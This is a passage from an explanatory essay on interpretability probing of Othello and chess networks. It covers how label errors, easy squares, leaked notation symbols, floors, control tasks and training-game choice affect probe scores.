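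The removal test also does little to answer the objection about searching for labels. If the directions used by a probe for who placed each disc were removed, that probe might well fail in the same way, even though its labels ignore every flip. The test can show where the information behind a set of labels lies, but it can't show that the network uses those categories. The interventions and the symmetry of the rules are better evidence that it does.

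Researchers can also make the objection easier to judge by limiting the search in advance. Garg recommends stating the target, the full input and the simple facts to compare against before looking at any probe scores. When the right categories are unknown, as they were for Othello-GPT, a researcher can try different schemes on one set of games, record each one, and confirm the chosen scheme on fresh games and, if possible, on a newly trained network.

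## How far wrong or undetermined labels can lower a score

Even when the categories suit the network, some labels may be wrong. *AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong, on average, in ten datasets widely used to test classifiers of images, text and sound. Errors at that rate would matter for board probes, whose best scores are within half a percentage point of 100%. A researcher who knows the label error rate can work out how much of a probe's shortfall label errors could explain.

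### Random errors in the test labels

Let *a* be the probe's true accuracy, the share of squares it reads correctly, and let *e* be the share of test labels that are wrong. The simplest assumption is that label errors are random, meaning that a label is equally likely to be wrong whether the probe is right or wrong, and that a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other *K* − 1 categories.

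The probe can match a label in two ways. Both are right on a share *a*(1 − *e*) of squares. Both are wrong on a share (1 − *a*)*e*, and there they agree by chance once in *K* − 1 times. The observed accuracy *A* is the sum:

$$A = a(1-e) + \frac{(1-a)\,e}{K-1}$$

For an Othello probe with three categories, a true accuracy of 99% and 5% wrong labels, this gives 0.9405 + 0.00025, or 94.1%. The probe misreads one square in a hundred but seems to misread six. Solving the equation for *a* recovers the true accuracy from the observed one:

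$$a = \frac{A - \dfrac{e}{K-1}}{1 - \dfrac{eK}{K-1}}$$

In the example, this is (0.94075 − 0.025)/0.925, which is 99% again.

Random label errors lower a weak probe's score less than a strong one's, because the weak probe has fewer correct answers to lose. The gap between the two scores is multiplied by 1 − *eK*/(*K* − 1), where *e* is the fraction of labels that are wrong and *K* is the number of categories. In Karvonen's chess experiment, which had 13 categories, the trained network scored 24.9 points more than the untrained one. If 5% of the test labels had been wrong at random, the gap would still have been about 23.6 points. The comparison with an untrained network can therefore still be useful when label errors lower the best score by five points.

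### A limit that needs no assumption

Label errors are often not random, but there is a limit on their effect that holds for errors of any kind. A correct label always gives the right verdict on the probe. A wrong label can turn a correct answer into an apparent mistake, or a mistake into an apparent success, but it changes the verdict on one square only. The observed and true accuracy can therefore differ by at most the label error rate:

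$$|A - a| \le e$$

With an observed accuracy of 94.1% and 5% wrong labels, the true accuracy must be between 89.1% and 99.1%. The formula for random errors gives 99.0%, close to the top of this range, because nearly every random label error lowers an accurate probe's score. The true accuracy is close to 89.1% if the probe has learned to reproduce the wrong labels.

If a chess program fails to move the rook when castling, its wrong labels can lower a probe's score by their full share or not at all. Just after White castles kingside, the labels for h1 and f1 are wrong, which is two of 64, or 3.1%. A probe that reads every square correctly matches 96.9% of the labels. But a probe trained on the program's labels could learn to predict a rook on h1 and an empty f1 when the white king is on g1. It would then match 100% of the labels while misreading 3.1% of the board.

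### Errors in the training labels

Both formulas describe how wrong test labels affect a trained probe's score. Wrong training labels have a different effect because they change the probe itself.

If the training errors are random, the correct label is still the most common one for any given pattern of activations, as long as *e* is below (*K* − 1)/*K*, or two-thirds for three categories. A probe trained on enough examples assigns the correct label a lower probability than it would with clean data, but can still rank it first. When there are few examples, the errors also distort the probe's weights and reduce its true accuracy.

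A researcher can isolate this damage by corrupting the training labels and keeping the test labels clean. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) did this with 113 two-category text datasets, flipping between 0% and 50% of the training labels. The researchers normally used validation scores to choose among several types of probe, but skipped that step here because the validation labels were corrupted too.

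Patterned errors, such as reversed labels after an Othello pass, are more troublesome than random ones because a probe may be able to learn them. Testing on new games does not expose the problem if the same program labelled those games. George, Nodet and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of error in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*. They gave 30% of examples a random label in one experiment and used imperfect rules of thumb to label examples in the other, where the errors clustered in cases the rules got wrong. They consider random errors simpler to deal with and very different from those in real datasets.

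### Estimating the label error rate

A researcher can estimate *e* by checking a random sample of labels against a more reliable source. In a board game, a second, independently written program can check every label, so sampling is unnecessary unless both programs might share a fault. Sampling is useful when a person has to replay the games or judge the examples.

The sample should contain positions from different games, because squares from one game are not independent. Suppose a fault has reversed the owner of every disc in 2% of positions. Someone who checks all 64 squares on eight boards examines 512 labels, but has an 85% chance of finding no errors. If they found none and treated the labels as independent, they would conclude that the error rate was below about 0.7%. The true rate would be 1.8% if discs covered nine-tenths of the squares.

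Taking one random square from each of 500 positions, all from different games, gives 500 independent labels. If ten are wrong, the estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% interval of about 1.1% to 3.6%. Checking the other squares on the same boards takes little extra work once the games have been replayed, and it narrows the interval if errors are scattered. It helps much less if errors affect whole boards at a time, because the sample still contains only 500 boards.

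If a three-category probe scored 96% on these data, the formula for random errors would put its true accuracy at 97.9%, but the interval for *e* would allow anything from 97.1% to 99.6%. Label errors could therefore explain anywhere from about a quarter to about nine-tenths of the four-point shortfall. Finding 40 errors in 2,000 labels would narrow the interval for *e* to between 1.5% and 2.7%.

### Why checking only the probe's mistakes is misleading

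Checking the squares where the probe and the label disagree is a quick way to find a labeling bug, because label errors are concentrated there. In the earlier example, with a true accuracy of 99% and 5% random label errors, the label is wrong in 84% of disagreements.

That 84% depends on the probe as well as the labels, so it does not measure label quality. With the same labels but a probe whose true accuracy is 80%, the label is wrong in only 19% of disagreements. Counting the label errors found by checking disagreements gives a minimum for *e*, because it leaves out every wrong label that the probe agrees with. If a probe had fully learned the castling fault, there would be no disagreements to check and the minimum would be zero.

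Deleting the wrong labels found among the disagreements has the same flaw and can inflate the score. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong, and a probe has learned to reproduce half of these errors but reads every other square correctly. It misreads 2.5% of squares and disagrees with the labels on a different 2.5%, so its observed and true accuracy are both 97.5%. If the researcher checks the disagreements and deletes the wrong labels, the score rises to 100%, even though the probe still misreads the same squares.

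The bias can be worse when labels are a matter of judgement. If all the labels are correct and a probe is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who discards half of its mistakes as "unclear" raises its score to 94.7%. The reviewer never checked the probe's successes, where they might have found just as many unclear cases.

In a game, the best remedy is to find the cause of the errors, fix the labelling program and regenerate all the labels, including those the probe matched. Otherwise, the researcher can correct the labels in the random audit sample and score the probe on that sample alone. This score is less precise, but the probe's answers don't affect which labels are scored. For example, if a probe gets 495 of 500 independent labels right, the 95% interval for its accuracy is 97.7% to 99.6%.

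### A grammar dataset with disputed labels

Outside games, the rate of wrong labels may be uncertain because no program can supply the right answer. The Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), for example, labels English sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. When Kantamneni and colleagues probed the language model Gemma-2-9B for this distinction, their probes classified some sentences as ungrammatical that CoLA had labeled grammatical. Most of these sentences turned out to be ungrammatical.

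They then took 1,000 random sentences from the dataset and asked three other language models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, to judge each one. The majority verdict differed from the label for 25% of the sentences. In an earlier check with native English speakers as judges, the disagreement rate was 13%.

Neither figure is the label error rate, because judges also make mistakes. If the native speakers were right and the two samples of sentences were comparable, the language models' majority verdict was wrong at least 12% of the time. A majority vote removes mistakes that only one model makes, but not those that the models share. A probe that matched 75% of the original labels would be 100% accurate if 25% of them were wrong at random, but only 84% accurate if 13% were.

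Kantamneni and colleagues also trained three probes on the original labels and tested them against the majority verdicts. One was a linear probe on the model's activations. The other two used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One used 128 features, and the other used a single feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text. All three probes were about as accurate overall as the original labels. On the sentences whose labels the judges had rejected, the single-feature probe did best and the linear probe did considerably worse than the other two.

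With only two categories, a probe gets a sentence whose label the judges rejected right by disagreeing with that label. The ranking therefore suggests that the probes with more inputs had learned more of the labelling errors. It does not show that the single-feature probe was better at recognising grammar, since even random guessing would get half of the rejected cases right. The single-feature probe's overall accuracy was about the same as the others', so it must have done worse on the sentences whose labels the judges accepted.

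### Automatic detection of wrong labels

Most automatic detectors also rely on disagreement. They train a classifier on the suspect data and rank the labels by how strongly the classifier favours another answer. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared many versions of this method on images and tabular data. Each detector flagged as many labels as were actually wrong, and the study measured the share of wrong labels that the detector missed.

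No detector was best everywhere. The most reliable one averaged the classifier's probabilities over the whole of training, then compared the assigned category with its strongest rival. These are some of its results:

| Image dataset | Type of error | Labels that were wrong (%) | Wrong labels missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | random, added artificially | 20.0 | 7.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | each category confused with one other, added artificially | 20.0 | 17.7 |
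| CIFAR-10N | real | 9.0 | 23.4 |
| Clothing1M | real | 38.3 | 28.4 |
| Food-101N | real | 18.5 | 35.1 |

The detector flagged as many labels as there were wrong ones, so for each wrong label it missed, it flagged a correct one by mistake. On Food-101N, about 35% of the flagged labels were correct, so deleting them all would have discarded many good examples. The test also gave the detectors the true error rate, so it does not show that they can estimate *e*. Pickler and colleagues left text datasets and transformers, the type of network behind language models, for future work.

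Methods for detecting mislabelled examples are especially likely to flag correct labels in rare categories. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with 100 points, 10 of them in one category. The researchers mislabelled five points from each category, but the ten labels with the worst detector scores all belonged to the rarer one. The classifier's confidence in that category was too low, so even its correct labels scored badly. Calibration, which adjusts a classifier's confidence to match how often it is right, largely removed this bias across 19 datasets. It worked with a few dozen clean examples, but gave little benefit when the calibration examples contained the same kind of errors as the rest of the data.

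In chess, most squares rarely hold a queen, so an uncalibrated detector might flag many correct queen labels. Deleting those labels would remove some of the hardest cases from the test.

Cleaning a dataset also requires deciding how many labels to remove. When George and colleagues chose this number using validation labels with the same errors as the training data, cleaning worked no better than leaving the data alone. They often ended up removing nothing, because the errors looked like a normal part of the data. Results usually improved when the validation labels were clean.

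Label-error detectors assume that the classifier can learn the correct pattern well enough for wrong labels to stand out. In a probing experiment, this assumption fails if the network does not represent a square, because the classifier will then disagree with correct labels too, and the detector cannot tell a missing representation from a bad label. In a board game, the detector's flags are useful starting points for finding a bug, but determining whether each label is wrong requires replaying the moves.

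### When the input does not determine the answer

Sometimes every label is correct, but the inputs do not contain enough information to predict them all. George and colleagues give the example of an input that belongs to one category with 99% probability and to another with 1%. When the rarer outcome occurs, its label is correct, although a detector would probably flag it as an error.

Choosing the most probable category for each example gives the highest expected accuracy, which equals the average probability of that category over the test examples. If the most probable category has a 70% chance in every case, even a predictor that uses the input perfectly is expected to score only 70%. Accuracy at predicting chess ratings is limited in this way.

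Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, deliberately created the problem by training one network on two games with the same board and notation. One was ordinary Othello. In the other, NoMidFlip, only the two outermost discs in a captured line change colour. Many move sequences are legal in both games but lead to different boards, and the network's input does not include a label for the game.

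If a researcher labelled each board according to the game that produced it, the moves would not fully determine the labels. Chawla and colleagues avoided this by training a separate board probe for each set of rules. Under NoMidFlip rules, for example, each legal sequence of moves leads to exactly one board, so the highest possible accuracy is again 100%.

They also wanted to know whether the network tracks which game is being played, and here the uncertainty cannot be avoided. They therefore trained the probe to predict the probability of each game instead of its name. They could compute this probability exactly, because their program chose every move at random from the legal ones. If a game offers *n* legal moves at some point, each has a probability of 1/*n*, and multiplying these fractions gives the probability of the whole sequence under that game's rules:

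$$P(\text{moves} \mid \text{game}) = \frac{1}{n_1} \times \frac{1}{n_2} \times \cdots \times \frac{1}{n_t}$$

The two games were equally common in the training data, so the probability of each game is its result divided by the sum of both. Suppose the number of legal moves has differed between the games at only two turns, first with 8 in Othello and 10 in NoMidFlip, then with 6 and 9. The odds in favour of Othello are then (10 × 9) to (8 × 6), or 90 to 48, so its probability is 65.2%. A move that is legal in only one of the games shows which game is being played.

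A perfect probe would be right in only 65.2% of such cases if the label is the game's name. It can score 100% when the target is the computed probability, so a lower score again indicates a fault in the probe or the network. The choice of label matters less for training, because a probe trained on enough games labelled by name will also approach the correct probabilities.

Chawla and colleagues scored the probe as 100% minus the difference between its probability and the computed one. A probe that always answers 50% can score well on this measure, getting 90% when the computed probability is 60%. They therefore trained a second probe on the list of moves and their positions in the game, without using the network. Probes on the network's first four layers scored no higher than this one, while those on the last four scored higher, at about 90%.

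## How a dataset can make a probe score look better than it is

A dataset with correct labels can inflate a probe's score if the probe can predict many of the labels without a representation of the board. This happens when most squares are empty, when pieces have not yet moved, when test positions repeat training positions, or when the answer appears in the text of the game. Wrong labels usually lower the score.

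### Empty squares and pieces that have not moved

A chess game starts with 32 empty squares, and no move adds a piece, so always guessing "empty" is right at least half the time. After ten captures, it is right on 42 of the 64 squares, or 65.6%. Early in the game, the starting position is a better guess. If ten different pieces have moved to the middle of the board without a capture, the starting position is still right on 44 squares, or 68.8%. If a probe can detect roughly how far the game has gone, it can output the better guess for each square. Such guesses may account for much of the 74.7% that Karvonen's best probe scored on the larger untrained chess network.

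Karvonen and colleagues reduce the problem by leaving out empty squares and pieces on their starting squares. They score the rest with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of pieces a classifier reports that are really there) and recall (the share of pieces really there that it reports). Leaving out the easy squares lowered their linear probe's F1 score only from 0.99 to 0.98, so the probe identified pieces that had moved almost as well as the others.

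The same change had a much larger effect when Karvonen and colleagues reconstructed boards from the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on the network's first layer, where linear probes find very little board information. The F1 score was 0.01 without pieces on their starting squares and 0.52 with them. Early in a game, a character's position in the text is enough to reconstruct most of the board.

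An F1 score can still be high for a property that is usually true. If a player may still castle in 80% of positions, always answering "yes" scores 0.89. Karvonen and colleagues trained linear probes for several such properties on their chess network and on one with random weights. These are some of the F1 scores:

| Property | Trained network | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Piece on a given square, without starting squares | 0.98 | 0.26 |
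| Player to move has a queen | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Player to move may still castle | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Player to move is in check | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| A piece is pinned | 0.67 | 0.00 |

One paper attributes high probe scores on an untrained network to correlations with the move number and to patterns in the notation, such as the "0-0" that records castling.

### Positions that appear in both sets

Splitting the data by game keeps neighbouring positions together, but different games can still share their opening moves. Othello has four possible first moves and three replies to each, so every game begins with one of 12 pairs of moves. A training set of a few hundred random games will almost certainly contain them all. In a chess transcript, the first full stop comes before any move, so every game contributes an identical starting position. Human games also share much longer openings than random games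 do, because players repeat popular ones.

Removing test positions whose move sequences also occur in the training set can still leave the same boards in both sets because, as Li and colleagues point out, different orders of moves can lead to the same board. A researcher can also check for repeated boards and report accuracy by move number, so that high accuracy on familiar openings does not hide lower accuracy later in the game.

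### Symbols that state the answer

The perfect score for check in the table cannot show that the network worked out the check from the positions of the pieces. Chess notation marks a check with "+", and Karvonen and colleagues read the activations just before White's move, so whenever White is in check, Black's last move in the text ends with that symbol. A one-line program that looks for it would also score 1.00. The untrained network's score of zero makes the perfect score look impressive, but it may have scored zero because checks are rare and random weights blend one recent character with all the others.

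Kutasov and Steinberg tested the effect of the "+" symbol in a five-day project for ARENA, an AI safety research training programme. They studied 30 sparse-autoencoder features that Karvonen and colleagues had found to be perfect classifiers of check. When they deleted the "+", these features almost never became active, although White was still in check.

The network uses the features to choose moves. When Kutasov and Steinberg activated them artificially in positions without a check, a king move became by far the network's strongest prediction. An intervention can therefore succeed even when a feature gets its information from a symbol in the text.

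Yusuf's *Checking out models* reports a follow-up by a team at the Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford, which measured how often the network predicted a legal move when the player was in check. It did so 99.3% of the time with the "+" that marks check and 57.6% without it. After further training on 10,000 games with every "+" removed, the rates were 97.9% with the symbol and 92.2% without it. These figures measure legal moves, so they do not show how much a check probe's score would fall.

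Yusuf concludes that the original network does not detect that it is in check without the symbol. The network may instead have followed the notation even when the board contradicted it, because every check in the training data carried a "+", which makes a missing "+" strong evidence that there is no check. Kutasov and Steinberg also cut texts off just before a "+" and found that the network predicted the symbol about 97% of the time. This suggests that it can usually detect that a move gives check. However, they tested only places where a "+" followed, so the figure does not account for false alarms.

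A researcher can avoid this leak by reading the activations at the last character of the move, before the "+" appears. The "+" is less of a problem for labels of individual squares because it does not show what is on any particular square. The moves themselves do reveal this information, since "Nf3" means that a knight has just moved to f3.

### Counting whole boards

A probe with high accuracy per square can still make at least one mistake on many boards. If errors were independent, a probe with accuracy *a* on each square would get all 64 squares right on a fraction *a*⁶⁴ of boards. That is about 60% of boards at 99.2% accuracy and about 77% at 99.6%, the accuracy of Karvonen's best chess probe.

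Errors tend to occur together on the same board, because a network that misses one chess move usually gets both affected squares wrong. At 99.2% accuracy per square, a board has 0.51 errors on average. The share of fully correct boards could then be anywhere from 48.8%, if no board had more than one error, to 99.2%, if all the errors fell on boards where every square was wrong. The researcher therefore has to count correct boards directly.

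Whole-board accuracy gives no credit for getting only the easy squares right, so a probe that always answers "empty" scores zero. But it is very sensitive to label errors. If one label in a thousand is wrong at random, 6.2% of boards contain at least one error. A test set with many early positions can still inflate the score, because the metric doesn't account for how difficult the boards are.

### The floor, the ceiling and the normalised score

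A researcher can also keep the easy squares and measure how much of the score simple facts alone could produce. Garg specifies the target *T* that the probe predicts, the full input *I* that the network receives, and a restricted input *O* that contains only simple facts about *I*. The floor is the best score possible from *O*, and the ceiling is the best possible from *I*. The network computes its activations from *I*, so they cannot contain more information about *T* than *I* does.

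For a numerical target, Garg measures the score as *R*², the share of the target's variance that the predictions explain. The floor is then

$$\text{floor} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

The top of the fraction is the variance that remains in *T*, on average, when *O* is known. The ceiling has the same formula with *I* in place of *O*. For categories, such as the contents of a square, Garg uses accuracy instead. The normalised score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

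$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

It is 0 at the floor and 1 at the ceiling. It is negative when a probe does worse with the activations than another predictor does with the simple facts.

Adding easy squares to the test does not change the normalised score. Suppose a probe gets 90% of the difficult squares right and guessing from the simple facts gets 60%. With a ceiling of 100%, the normalised score is 30/40, or 75%. If the researcher adds an equal number of empty squares that both methods always get right, the accuracies rise to 95% and 80%, and the normalised score is 15/20, still 75%.

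Researchers seldom know the true floor, so they estimate it. Garg trains several kinds of model on *O*, including linear models, small neural networks and gradient-boosted decision trees, which combine many simple trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. Garg uses the best model's score as the estimate.

Garg also tried the method on small networks trained to combine the results of several scientific studies, where the floor and ceiling can be calculated exactly. When the studies became noisier, a probe's *R*² for their total precision fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The normalised score rose from 0.78 to 0.82. So the raw score fell because the data contained less information, and the network still recovered a similar share of what was available.

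### Othello without the flips

For Othello, where the ceiling is 100%, Garg estimated the floor on 1,000 games of random legal play, using three move summaries that don't simulate flips. The smallest contains only the move number and the square's position. The second adds whether the square was among the last four moves, which player moved there, and how far the square is from the latest move. The largest also includes whether anyone has played on the square, who did, and how many moves ago, so it describes the board as it would be if discs never changed colour.

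Always guessing the commonest category would be right 46% of the time on these data. The table gives the floors and the share of the headroom that probes on Othello-GPT recovered, all in per cent:

| Labels | Largest set of facts allowed | Floor | Nonlinear probe | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | move number and square | 62 | 72 | 33 |
| Colour | recent moves | 66 | 68 | 24 |
| Colour | who placed the disc | 80 | 45 | −30 |
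| Mine/yours | move number and square | 62 | 96 | 96 |
| Mine/yours | recent moves | 66 | 95 | 96 |
| Mine/yours | who placed the disc | 81 | 92 | 92 |

The nonlinear colour probe had an accuracy of 89.2%. Garg rounds the highest colour floor to 80%, but the normalised scores imply that it was about 80.4%. The calculation is then

$$U = \frac{89.2 - 80.4}{100 - 80.4} = \frac{8.8}{19.6} \approx 0.45$$

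so the probe recovered about 45% of the headroom. The linear colour probe's accuracy was 74.5%, which gives −5.9/19.6, or −30%. If it got every empty square right, it was right on only about 53% of occupied squares. Knowing who placed each disc and ignoring all flips gives 64%.

Part of this difference comes from the type of model. The 80% floor came from decision trees, which can combine facts in ways a linear probe cannot. A linear model using the same facts scored 76%, still slightly better than the linear probe.

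The negative score from the linear colour probe provides no evidence that the network computes flips, but it doesn't show that the network fails to compute them. With mine/yours labels, which suit the way the network stores the board, a linear probe on the same network had an accuracy of 98.6% and recovered 92% of the headroom.

The activations might still add information to the simple facts even when a probe on the activations alone scores below the floor. Conditional probing tests this by training one probe on the facts and activations together and checking whether it scores higher than a probe trained on the facts alone.

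Garg's 45% for the nonlinear colour probe is probably too low for a different reason. The probe had only about 4,700 training positions per square, fewer than Li and colleagues used. Their best nonlinear colour probe was 98.3% accurate, which would be about 91% of the headroom if their data had the same floor. Their nonlinear probes are therefore much stronger evidence than Garg's that the network accounts for flips.

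### How the choice of facts affects the floor

The linear colour probe recovers 33% of the headroom or falls 30% below the floor, depending on which summary the researcher chooses. Garg recommends fixing the summary in advance and, when no single choice is obvious, reporting several that build on one another. For chess, one summary might be a list of the last piece to arrive on each square, made without working out which square each piece left.

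Simple rules of thumb about flips would raise the floor above what even Garg's largest Othello summary gives. That summary also describes only one square at a time. A summary of who played on every square and how long ago would determine the full order of moves, and therefore the board. The true floor would then be 100%, and any lower estimate would reflect the limitations of the model trained on the summary.

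The floor also matters outside board games. Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on Llama-2, a family of language models, to predict the coordinates of named places. For places around the world, the probes reached an *R*² of 0.88 on the smaller model and 0.91 on the larger one. Garg calculated a floor from the spelling of the names alone, using counts of every sequence of two to four characters. This gave an *R*² of 0.61, well below the probes' scores.

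For places in New York City, spelling gave a floor of 0.33, with a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.37. The probe scored 0.22 on the smaller model and 0.36 on the larger one, so neither score clearly exceeds the floor. Many names contain a borough or a number that helps to locate the place, and a probe could use these even if the model has no map of the city. Garg sets the unknown true ceiling to 1, which makes positive normalised scores too low, while an underestimated floor makes them too high. The New York comparison does not depend on the ceiling because it compares the probe scores directly with the floor.

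Garg's paper is a single-author preprint from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it. Garg used coding agents for some of the analysis and reports inspecting their work. Two of the results agree closely with earlier ones. Repeating the New York probe on the smaller model gave 0.218, compared with the published 0.219, and the linear colour probe scored 74.5%, compared with the 75% to 76% that Hazineh and colleagues found on their own network.

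### Untrained networks and random labels

Researchers more often compare a probe's score with the untrained-network baseline. A large difference rules out that the probe and the network's architecture alone produced the score, but it doesn't show what training added. Training raised the accuracy of Li and colleagues' best linear colour probe by about six points, to 79.6%, but predictions based only on who placed each disc are about 80% accurate. Training may only have made it easier for the probe to read who placed each disc.

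A probe may also learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a way to measure this capacity. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random part of speech and used it wherever the word occurred. A probe could get these labels right only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

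Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A probe with one intermediate stage scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo, because it could learn arbitrary labels almost as well. Reducing the intermediate stage from 1,000 numbers to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points.

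Control tasks can reveal a difference between trained and untrained networks that accuracy alone misses. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on a version whose context-processing layers had random weights. But selectivity, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, was 31.4 points on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained version. The probe was worse at identifying individual words from the trained layer, yet predicted parts of speech just as well. Hewitt and Liang conclude that it must have relied on something the network had learned beyond the identity of each word.

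Accuracy on random labels is an imperfect measure of a probe's capacity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same label in the control task, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the language model for answers instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on random labels, 19.80 points below its score on parts of speech, which made it the least selective method in the comparison by this measure, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe.

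A probe can also have high selectivity when the text gives it the answer. For example, a linear probe could detect check from the "+" but do badly on random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, nevertheless takes high selectivity as a sign that the network genuinely encodes the property.

Full board positions rarely recur, so a probe that memorised a random label for each one could rarely use those labels in new games. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control that is easier to adapt. Its probes predict whether activations from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will work when patched into another run. Activations from earlier steps work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only the step. The control shuffles the real labels among activations from the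 same step. In the main analysis, all 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

For a board probe, the researcher could shuffle whole boards among games at the same move number and train a new probe on them. This probe could learn only what is typical at that stage of a game, such as which squares are usually empty or still hold their starting pieces. Subtracting its score from the original probe's score would therefore remove the benefit of those easy squares. The difference would still include any benefit from leaked answers, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to the text as well as their link to the network's own representation of the board.

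## When the games the model learned from are the weak point

All of these checks concern the positions used to train and test the probe. The network itself learned from a separate dataset of games. If those games were too few or too similar, the network may never have learned to work out the whole board. A probe will then score badly even with perfect labels. The low score will be accurate for that network, but it will be weak evidence about what the same kind of network could learn from better games.

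Researchers also need to keep the games they use for probing separate from the games that trained the network. A network may have memorised its training games, so a probe tested on them can score higher than it would on new ones. Chawla and colleagues, for example, sampled the 100,000 games for their probes independently of the games that trained their networks.

### Championship and random games in Othello

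For the championship version of Othello-GPT, Li and colleagues collected 140,526 games from two websites and used 80% of them, about 112,000, for training. The 20 million random games behind the other version were about 178 times as many. The table shows how often each network's first-choice move was illegal, and the accuracy of the best probe at any layer, all in per cent:

| Network | Illegal moves | Linear colour probe | Nonlinear colour probe |
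|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29 | 73.3 | 74.6 |
| Championship games | 5.17 | 76.4 | 90.6 |
| Random games | 0.01 | 79.6 | 98.3 |

The nonlinear probes are more informative here, because a linear probe misses much of the board when squares are labelled by colour. On average, the nonlinear probes misclassified six squares per board in the championship network and one in the random-game network. Their accuracy also peaked earlier in the championship network, at the fourth layer instead of the seventh.

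The championship network still learned something about the board. Its best probe was 16 percentage points more accurate than the best probe on the untrained network. It also beat the 80% accuracy that Garg got on random games using only who placed each disc, so the network probably tracks some flips, although that baseline may be different for championship games.

### Three explanations for the gap

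In *large language models learn to represent the world*, a blog post about these results, the writer gjm first suggested that the network was too small to learn both legal moves and good strategy. After a discussion of the games in the comments, gjm came to think that the championship network had seen too few of them. As gjm noted, Li and colleagues did not train a network on an equally small set of random games, which would have tested this directly.

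Another explanation is that championship games have too little variety. Strong players reach only some of the possible positions and play only some of the legal moves. One commenter gave the example of promotion in chess, where players nearly always choose a queen, so a model could need a great many grandmaster games to learn which other pieces are allowed.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also favours this explanation. It describes tests of whether a network's picture of the game is coherent. An Othello network trained on random games passed these tests, while one trained on championship games failed. The survey attributes the difference to random play covering more of the possible positions. But unless the two training sets were the same size, the number of games could explain the difference equally well.

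Lack of variety doesn't easily explain the illegal moves. As gjm pointed out, if a network learned that only good moves were allowed, its first choice would still be legal. Unfamiliar positions are also an unlikely cause. Li and colleagues split the championship games at random, so the test games came from the same kind of play as the training games.

A third possibility is that strong play makes part of the board irrelevant. To predict random play well, a network has to identify every legal move, which depends on discs all over the board. A strong player's move may depend on one corner, so a network could predict that move while ignoring discs elsewhere.

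Li and colleagues found some evidence against this. For each square, they changed the network's representation of the disc there and measured how far the probability of the network's top move fell. In the random-game network, the squares that mattered were nearly always those that made the move legal. In the championship network, many other squares mattered too. This suggests that predicting strong play requires information about more of the board than predicting random play does. However, the method relies on the probe to change the right disc, and the championship network's best probe misclassified nearly one square in ten.

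### Millions of human chess games

Karvonen also suspected that the championship network was trained on too few games, and chose chess because far more human games are available. The chess networks trained on 16 million games from the website Lichess, 120 times as many as in the larger of the two Othello championship collections. In Karvonen's first published result, probes read 99.2% of squares correctly, and they reached 99.1% even on the smaller, 8-layer network in the later paper.

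The networks also use this board to choose moves. In 5,000 positions, Karvonen used the probe to edit the network's internal board, deleting a piece the network was about to move. The edit raised the share of the 16-layer network's moves that were legal on the board without that piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. Most of the illegal moves before the edit were attempts to move the missing piece.

Human games can therefore teach a network nearly the whole board. But Karvonen's experiment does not show that the number of games caused the Othello gap, because it also used a different game and players of a different skill level. Most chess moves change only two squares, whereas an Othello move can flip many discs. The chess players had an average rating of 1,690, weaker than champions, so their games probably included many more poor moves and unusual positions. This extra variety could have caused the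 improvement.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained several language models on different numbers of Othello games. The models predicted the next move well when they had trained on many games. In some cases, Yuan and Søgaard could also match the models' features to the right squares with up to 99% accuracy, without labelled examples. This suggests the models had learned the layout of the board, but a model could learn the layout without tracking which discs have flipped.

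### Equal numbers of random and human games

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, by András Balogh and Márk Jelasity, comes closer to the missing experiment. They trained chess networks of the same design on six sets of games, including one of 500,000 random games and one of 500,000 high-quality games. The table gives the results, in per cent, for networks trained only to predict the next part of a move. The last column covers only squares that hold a piece or where the probe predicts one.

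| Training games | Legal moves | Probe, all squares | Probe, pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.34 | 84.2 | 60.1 |
| 2 million random | 99.14 | 91.8 | 78.6 |
| 10 million random | 99.86 | 95.5 | 88.1 |
| 500,000 high-quality | 96.40 | 90.1 | 74.7 |
| 8 million engine | 99.77 | 96.4 | 88.6 |
| 16 million Lichess | 99.85 | 97.0 | 91.8 |

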